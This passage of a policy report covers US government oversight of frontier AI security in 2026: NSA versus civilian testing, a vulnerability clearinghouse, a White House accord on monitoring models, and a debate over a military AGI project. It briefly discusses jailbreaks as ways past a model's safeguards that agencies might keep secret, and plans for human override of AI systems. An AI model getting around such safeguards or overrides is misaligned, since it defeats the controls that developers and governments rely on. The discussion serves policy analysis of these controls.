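Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected too. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish research where possible. Budd pointed to two CAISI reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One, from September 2025, described security flaws that an American business would want to know about before using DeepSeek's models. He cited the other, from May 2026, for its comparison of Chinese and American models' abilities. The Action Plan had asked for much the same kind of report a year earlier.

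The letter does not seem to have changed much. By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of the same reporting, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year and reports that the director who followed the April appointee resigned after a few months and that the head of its parent institute is filling in.

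CAISI co-signed the joint guidance on control incidents that the NSA issued in October, so it can still publish advice alongside the security agencies. CAISI's own test results were more useful to outsiders because other researchers could check them.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The June order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, with companies that choose to take part. It has to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA.

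Models like Mythos can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If five banks use similar models to scan the same free program, its two volunteer maintainers may get five reports of one flaw and no help fixing it. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and get the fixes to users.

The Treasury is an odd choice to run the program. CISA already coordinates between the researchers who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them, and Commerce's standards institute, NIST, runs the national database of known flaws. The Action Plan had recommended that Homeland Security set up a center for sharing information about AI threats. But the Treasury is the government's main contact for banks on cybersecurity, and banks are among the most likely targets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also pushed for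 the order, and CISA, which lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, may not have had the people for a new program.

There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has done. The Treasury does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how quickly software makers fixed them, figures that would show whether it adds anything to CISA's existing system. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget. The Service also warned that collecting sensitive data about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of confirmed but unfixed flaws would be especially valuable to them.

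It would also be valuable to the NSA, which advises the clearinghouse. The order doesn't address whether the agency may use a flaw reported there against a foreign target before the fix is ready.

### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process applies when a federal agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017, and they seem to be the latest public version.

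The agency reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five to say whether the flaw matters to their work. If the agencies disagree, the question goes to a board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could produce. It tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. If it chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

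In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process. It didn't publish how many it kept.

AI strains the process in two ways. First, a board that meets about once a month can't discuss thousands of flaws one at a time, so it would need general rules, such as automatic disclosure for any flaw in hospital equipment. Second, the 2017 rules exclude the misuse of a product's ordinary features. A jailbreak arguably falls under that exclusion, because the attacker only types text into the product as any user would. So an agency that learned a new way past Claude's safeguards might not have to report it to anyone.

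Section 710 of S. 4615 would have the NSA director evaluate these problems. The director is a poor choice because the NSA runs the secretariat and benefits when the government keeps a flaw secret. An inspector general's report would be more convincing.

Developers can act without waiting for Congress, because the June order lets them attach conditions to how the government uses a model it has on loan. A developer could require the NSA to tell the software's maker whenever the model helps it find a flaw in American software. The NSA might refuse, but the developer would learn that before handing over the model.

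### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both checks.

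The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and the accord's text suggests only that the steps might become law "over time." It could still have some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about what it does. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make many of the same principles law.

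Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. An auditor who starts on December 31 will therefore have no agreed minimum standards to audit against for the first few weeks.

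The accord mostly concerns what models might do, and a company could meet all four commitments while a foreign intelligence service copied its weights. An auditor could also check who has access to the weights, but the published commitments don't clearly require it.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who had told senators in July that the intelligence office should keep out of operations. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to the president. The report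 should therefore arrive around February 12, 2027.

Clayton and Cairncross lead the work to carry out the accord, and the group has three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. Michael's committee will design ways for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But the reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the group has no durable strategy backed by Congress.

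Neither the Defense Secretary nor the NSA director has a formal role in the accord, because the companies hire their own auditors and report to their own boards. Defense Secretary Hegseth is a member of the Force under the reported charter. Rudd, the NSA director, is not among the officials named so far and would have to contribute through his superiors, Hegseth or Clayton. The Pentagon's main influence comes through Michael.

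Michael's job is awkward for Anthropic because he wrote the memo behind one of the company's designations as a supply-chain risk and is now designing the system through which it would report its own security failures. Anthropic's lawyers would worry less if the first report went to CISA.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA's biggest advantage is skill. It has broken into foreign networks for decades, and its 2013 budget request, leaked by Edward Snowden, was more than $10 billion. CAISI's budget is about a thousandth of that. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government reviews of AI models had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. The official said the government now feels ready to test models without the companies' help.

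Secret information makes the tests better. If the NSA knew from intercepts that a Chinese hacking unit had got into an American water company but couldn't work out how to take over its pumps, the agency could ask a new model for exactly that step, while a civilian tester would have to guess which step matters. Secret information also helps protect developers, since the most capable thieves work for states and the NSA routinely tracks them.

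Combining attack and defense in one agency can also help the public. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital signatures, and Microsoft fixed it before any known attack. An agency that did only defense might not have found it.

These are good reasons for the NSA to run the hacking tests. They are weaker reasons for it to make the final decision or be the developers' main contact, because the 2024 arrangement would have used the NSA's skill without giving it either role. The new system does avoid the delay of passing results through a second agency, which matters when a developer may be days from a release, but a deadline of a day or two would solve most of that problem.

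### The case against

The main worry is that the NSA will put attack ahead of defense. According to press reports, the agency spent years exploiting a Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue and told Microsoft about the flaw only after the tool was stolen. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack in May. WannaCry hit computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA would like copies of every frontier model, and a stolen model could do more damage than a single hacking tool.

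The second worry is surveillance. In 2013 Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law didn't authorize this, and Congress ended the program that year. People tell chatbots far more than a phone record contains. Testing a model doesn't give the NSA anyone's conversations. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, told an audience in August that a human will always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law, ExecutiveGov reports. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to civil liberties.

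Outsiders also have few ways to check the NSA's work. A 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its activities, even in response to public records requests. Congress's intelligence committees oversee it, but mostly in secret. In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology says an opaque process would let an administration block a model for political reasons and claim it was for security. The Defense Department isn't much more open, and Vincent reports that experts want its renamed AI office to tell the public as much as it used to.

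Foreign customers may care most. The protections in Executive Order 12333 for information about US persons do not cover a German hospital or a Brazilian bank. The European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States in 2015, and its replacement in 2020, both times because of American surveillance. If customers abroad believe that the NSA has a special relationship with American AI companies, some will choose a Chinese or French open-weight model they can run on their own machines. There are no good figures on how many would. American cloud companies kept growing abroad after the Snowden disclosures in 2013, which suggests that fewer customers would leave than the complaints suggest.

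### Would a civilian agency be more independent?

CAISI's year shows that a civilian agency isn't necessarily safe from politics. It lost a director within days, then its right to publish, and then some of its independence from the White House. It doesn't appear to have a statute of its own, so the Commerce Secretary or the president can change it at will, whereas the NSA's AI Security Center has had a basis in law since 2024. The most forceful act by any official covered here was Commerce's June order, which took Anthropic's best models off the market.

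Civilian control doesn't remove the NSA's influence either. In 2006 NIST, relying on the NSA's experts, approved a method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. After press reports in 2013 that the NSA had deliberately weakened the method, NIST told people to stop using it and later withdrew it. Any civilian AI tester would also have to rely on the NSA's experts.

The 2024 division still looks better than the present one. Under it, the NSA would run the hacking tests and hunt for foreign spies, while a civilian center would deal with the companies, test for other dangers and publish what it could. But Congress would have to establish the center in law, give its director a fixed term and require it to publish unclassified summaries. Without those protections, moving the lead back to Commerce would mostly change which officials take direction from the White House. Rudd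 could keep the final say on whether a model's hacking ability exceeds the threshold, provided the center received the reasons and could disagree in writing.

### Bills that would give the job to civilians

Congress has several models to choose from. The table compares the Senate's NSA pilot with three bills that rely mainly on civilian agencies.

| Bill | Lead | Main task | Can a company refuse? |
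|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4615, section 701 (2026) | NSA | Share intelligence about foreign attacks on AI companies | Yes |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (2026) | NIST | Write standards against distillation and for using AI in defense | Yes |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) | NIST and CISA, with a research center at the NSA | Track AI flaws and incidents | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy | Test advanced models before release | No |

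Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have 180 days to start working with companies, and would define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. A shared definition would be useful because the 2015 information-sharing law fits distillation poorly. The bill gives NIST a year to publish the standards once they are developed but sets no deadline for developing them, so NIST could comply for years without producing any.

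The 2024 bill by Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis would have had NIST and CISA adapt their systems for tracking software flaws to AI. The part about the NSA center became law that December in much-changed form. The civilian part doesn't seem to have become law, which helps explain why the NSA has a firmer legal footing today than the civilian agencies.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the 2025 bill, the only one of the four that would let a civilian department keep a model off the market. The Energy Department has nuclear scientists and secure laboratories, so it could handle classified tests better than Commerce. It has less experience with hacking, though, and would probably borrow people from the NSA.

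The NIST bill and the Senate's NSA pilot would work well together, because the pilot could not set standards and NIST does not gather intelligence on attackers. But the NIST bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was still in the House science committee when MeriTalk described it in October, and this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

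## Could the armed forces guard AI companies, or run AI development themselves?

The armed forces already advise AI companies, but they don't routinely guard commercial data centers in the United States or develop frontier models. The law would probably let US Cyber Command attack a foreign group that was stealing a model. In July 2026 the House voted to have the Defense Department study whether it should run its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches human experts across most kinds of work. There is a good case for more military protection but a much weaker one for a military-run project, because most of the security expected from such a project is available without changing who runs the research.

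The options below run from the least military involvement to the most.

| Option | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advice and warnings to companies | Exists and is voluntary |
| Physical defense of data centers | No standing military mission at commercial sites in the United States. The House has voted for a study of their security |
| Cyber operations against thieves | Legal authority exists, but no use of it over a stolen AI model is publicly known |
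| Development on government-secured sites | The government is offering federal land to companies, and the president has ordered a plan for high-security computing |
| A project run by the Defense Department | Proposed. The House has voted for a study |

### Guarding the buildings

Company guards, fences and the local police protect American data centers. Nuclear power plants have broadly the same protection, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires their guards to be able to defeat an attack of a defined size, and it stages mock assaults to check. Nobody sets such a standard for buildings that hold frontier model weights.

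Soldiers could guard AI companies' sites in some circumstances. Several governors sent the National Guard to nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and troops under a governor's command fall outside the Posse Comitatus Act. Protecting sites from drones is harder. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shot one down over its own data center could be committing a crime. The Defense Department's special powers to stop drones mainly cover its own sites and missions.

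Missile defense would protect data centers only as part of a larger area. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill includes $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield to help defend critical infrastructure in general, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. The House has taken a smaller step that is more relevant to theft. Members adopted an amendment to the 2027 defense bill from Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's list of amendments, *H.R. 8800*. It would have the department assess whether existing security frameworks for AI data centers address espionage by foreign states.

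The host country is responsible for defending a data center abroad. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Cloud companies spread their work over several sites in a region so that customers can keep operating if one fails, but these attacks hit more than one at once. Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

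None of this was theft, and a developer with a second copy of its weights loses no secrets when a drone destroys the first. But an emergency move means hurriedly making new copies at sites that may be less secure, while repair crews enter the damaged building. A developer that puts its best models in the Gulf therefore needs a plan for moving or erasing them under fire. It also has to trust the host government's staff and intelligence service, and air defenses don't protect against them.

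### Attacking the thieves

Cyber Command can act against a foreign group stealing weights if the president or the Defense Secretary authorizes it. The 2018 law on campaigns by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea applies to an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the American government or people. A series of break-ins at several developers might qualify, but a single theft from one company is less likely to. Section 394 of Title 10 fits better because it covers military cyber operations in response to malicious activity by a foreign power against a "United States person," which includes an American company.

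There are precedents outside AI. In 2018 Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda during the midterm elections. In 2021 General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command and the NSA, acknowledged that the military had acted against criminal ransomware groups. No similar operation over a stolen AI model appears to be public, though a successful one would probably stay secret.

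Cyber Command may have only hours to act effectively after a theft. Suppose hackers copy two terabytes of weights to a rented server in the Netherlands, intending to move them on to China. If the NSA spots the transfer at once, Cyber Command could corrupt the files or cut the connection. Once the weights reach several machines in China, it can't be sure of destroying every copy. Even the early operation has drawbacks, because the server is in an allied country. During a 2016 operation against Islamic State propaganda, American officials argued over whether to warn the countries whose servers they were about to enter. An attack could also end the access that let the NSA detect the theft.

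Distillation is a poor target for the military. Developers can close the accounts used for it themselves, and the copying would resume through another reseller after a military attack. Attacking a commercial company such as MiniMax would also give China a precedent for attacking an American competitor, and American developers have more to lose.

### Computing on government-secured sites

A company could keep control of its research while doing its most sensitive work on a site that the government protects. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, opened federal land to AI data centers and brought the Defense Secretary into the search for sites, according to Cowan's essay *The Soldier's Servant*. That month the Energy Department chose four of its own properties, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. In October the Air Force invited companies to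 lease land on five of its bases.

Leasing land on a military base gives a company a guarded perimeter, which makes it harder to break in or to park a van with listening equipment outside. The perimeter alone doesn't protect against a bribed engineer or a flaw in the company's software. These leases were officially meant to speed up data center construction, and a site chosen for its power supply may be a poor location for secret work.

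In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the president's science adviser and the budget director 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for providing military and intelligence agencies with enough computing power. They had to work with the Defense Secretary, the NSA director and others. The roadmap "should include" commissioning AI facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements," and a test range for national security uses of AI. On such a range, testers could let a model attack a replica of a water company's network without endangering a real one.

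The White House does not appear to have published the roadmap, and the memorandum doesn't require it to. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the memorandum is "driving the buildout" of high-security facilities. That is an overstatement, because the memorandum orders a plan and makes the work depend on money from Congress.

It is also unclear whether developers could use the new facilities. The memorandum describes them as supporting AI systems "operating at scale," which suggests they would run finished models for government users. That would leave the clusters where companies train their next models as exposed as before. Congress could change this by letting developers rent space for training if they met something like RAND's top security levels. Officials would then have to decide which companies got space, a decision as valuable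 to companies and as open to favoritism as the choice of trusted partners.

Section 4(f) could make models harder to protect. It gave the NSA director and three other officials until October 3 to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" that agencies can reach from several secure networks. Sharing saves agencies from each buying or building the same thing, but every network that receives a model is another place it could be stolen from.

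The memorandum also lets agencies "develop AI technologies internally" where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, but it provides no budget for a frontier model.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, the government program that people most often compare to the Manhattan Project, the Army's secret effort to build the atomic bomb. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, citing the news agency UPI, puts the mission's budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan, and says that 17 national laboratories will take part. Under NSPM-11, the Energy Secretary must also use the program to apply AI to national security.

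The comparison is misleading because the Genesis Mission applies AI to problems such as fusion and new materials, with companies as partners, and isn't an attempt to build a frontier model ahead of them. Host (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that companies contribute in the hope of earning revenue later. The mission's reported budget is less than a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But the national laboratories have scientists with security clearances, guarded sites and long experience of secret work with contractors, so a president who wanted a government AI project might well start there rather than at the Pentagon.

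### The committee that has to think about AGI

Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act required the Defense Secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach AGI. It must also assess what adversaries are doing and work out how commanders can keep the ability to override an AI system. The section does not require the committee to consider building such a system.

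The law puts the senior officers of every service and four under secretaries on the committee, but not the NSA director or the head of Cyber Command. The Secretary can add them. Without the NSA, the committee would find it much harder to judge how far China has got in AI.

As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the law doesn't require the department to announce it. They noted that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and that it might meet only three or four times before its report. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the insider-threat reporting bill, had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the department's plans. The report is due January 31, 2027, and the department must publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

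### Harrigan's amendment

Representative Pat Harrigan, who introduced the House bill on distillation standards in October, wrote the proposal that comes closest to a military AGI project. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rather than the Steering Committee, "assess the value" of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, defenses against Chinese spies and geopolitical consequences.

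Harrigan's amendment would not authorize the project or pay for it, but some of the officer's other new duties matter even if nobody builds it. The officer would have to plan how to protect weights and "core insights" from foreign states, define which AI systems would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them, and consider borrowing the Energy Department's rules for Restricted Data. Those rules treat information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no government contract. Applied to AI, they could make a company's own research a state secret. This may be the amendment's most far-reaching idea, though the officer would only have to review it.

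The House Rules Committee cleared the proposal for a vote as amendment 153. The amendment's official summary mentions tracking China's AI and preparing to counter it, but not the military AGI project. The House then adopted it by voice vote in a package of more than fifty amendments, which also dealt with submarine transfers, payment systems and prohibited dietary supplements. The vote therefore shows that nobody objected strongly enough to pull the amendment from the package, but it is poor evidence that the House wants such a project.

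Eastland reported on December 4 that leaders had not yet released the final text of the defense bill, so it is unknown whether Harrigan's provision survived.

If it becomes law this month, an answer could take a year. The department would have 180 days to report on how it had organized the work, then up to another 180 days to report its first findings, around the end of 2027, just as the Steering Committee was closing. The work would fall to the renamed Super Intelligence Office, which has several senior jobs empty. The office would also have a conflict of interest in judging whether it should lead the most ambitious project in its field. An assessment by outsiders, or separate assessments by the Energy Department and the Pentagon, would be more believable.

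### Where the idea came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government project in the June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would soon automate AI research itself, that the resulting systems would decide the military balance, and that startups could not protect them from Chinese spies. He therefore expected the government to step in by about 2027 or 2028, probably through close contracts with the companies, much as it works with aircraft makers. The essay was partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and it relied on a pace of progress that many people doubted at the time but that is more plausible now.

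In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI its first recommendation. According to Cowan, the commission wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give the work its DX rating, which puts an order ahead of almost everything else a supplier has promised to deliver. The proposal relied on money and priority rather than military command or secret laboratories, and security was not its main purpose.

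Aschenbrenner's, the commission's and Harrigan's routes would lead to quite different projects. A company that receives priority chips under a contract can still sell chatbots, publish research and refuse some kinds of work. A department-led project on a secret site probably couldn't sell chatbots or publish research, and its scientists would find it much harder to refuse work.

Critics have attacked the comparison itself. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A particularly important difference for security is that no company was selling atomic energy to the public in 1942, so the government could keep the work secret from the start. Frontier AI already has many millions of users, several competing developers and a large published literature, so a government project would have to make secret something that is mostly public.

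The argument for a department-run project depends on several claims, and a project could be a mistake if only one of them were false.

### Does it take a state to stop a state's spies?

As RAND's researchers concluded, companies need the government's help against the best foreign intelligence services. A secret project would go further by ending distillation of its own models, because no customer could query them.

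That supports giving companies help, but it doesn't show that the government is better at keeping secrets. The Manhattan Project had Army security officers, remote sites and wartime censorship, and Soviet agents still got the design of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union closely copied it for its first test, in 1949. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken the background-check records of about 21 million people from the government's personnel office. A spy service could use such records to find people to blackmail.

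A single project would at least have fewer entry points to guard than five or six companies, but it would also hold everything worth stealing.

### What would secrecy cost?

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to relax the rule at Los Alamos, where scientists from different groups met regularly to discuss the whole problem. The physicists thought this openness was essential to building the bomb in time, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division who was passing the design to Moscow.

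The same trade-off would be worse for an AI project. Security clearances would be hard to get for the industry's many foreign nationals, and researchers who disliked the rules could leave for a competitor, which few Los Alamos scientists could do during the war. To address the shortage of people, NSPM-11 calls for special pay and a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can draw on, but part-time advisers can't replace a staff that can train a frontier model.

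Secrecy would be easier if AI systems did most of the research, since a project might then need dozens of cleared people instead of thousands. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies something like this. That possibility is a good reason to prepare secure sites now, but a weak reason to move researchers into them yet, because research still needs a lot of people.

A secret project would also need Congress to fund all of its research every year. Companies pay for much of theirs by selling what they make, and investors cover the rest.

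### Is concentrated control safe?

Supporters can fairly say that private control is concentrated too, in a few chief executives. A single project would also have no American competitor to rush it, so it could stop to fix a dangerous model without losing customers.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, weighed these points in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and concluded against centralizing. Their main worry was that a single project would concentrate power. Several developers check one another, because customers, employees and the government can go elsewhere. When the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic, it signed agreements with eight other companies within three months. With one project there would be no other supplier, and a president who controlled the project could have abilities that Congress, the courts and the opposition lacked.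 Secrecy would make abuse harder to spot.

The dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more concrete. Whatever the merits of the "all lawful uses" clause when the department buys a product, no company would be there to object to it if the department ran the project itself.

The nuclear precedent is only partly reassuring. Congress transferred the atomic bomb from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1947. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs because they conflicted. A law creating an AI project could put civilians in charge and give safety decisions to a separate body from the start. Harrigan's amendment raises the question of the chain of command, but only for a project that the department leads.

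### How would rivals react?

The most developed objection is that a Manhattan Project for AI could provoke China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a project assumes rivals won't respond while the United States gains a permanent advantage. They expected rivals to respond, and said a rival could start with spying, move on to covert sabotage of training, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that if AGI would be as decisive as supporters say, the race to get it first gives the other side a reason to consider war.

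Both arguments are forecasts, and the one clear precedent is evidence against them. The Soviet Union stole the design of the American bomb and built its own rather than attack Los Alamos or the bomb factories. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted in 2025 that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or sabotage it reliably enough, for the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe to work. And China may react to American progress in much the same way whether companies or the military run the research.

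A declared military project would probably make things worse. Chinese officials can now tell themselves that American developers mostly want to sell software. They would have to treat a Pentagon project for AGI as a weapons program, and Chinese companies would likely lose whatever freedom they have to stay out of their own government's version.

The project couldn't be kept secret either. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programs could, by late 2027, train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. That would take several gigawatts of electricity, the output of several large nuclear reactors. Power lines and cooling plants of that size show up in commercial satellite photographs months before the first chip is switched on, so Beijing would have months to decide how to respond.
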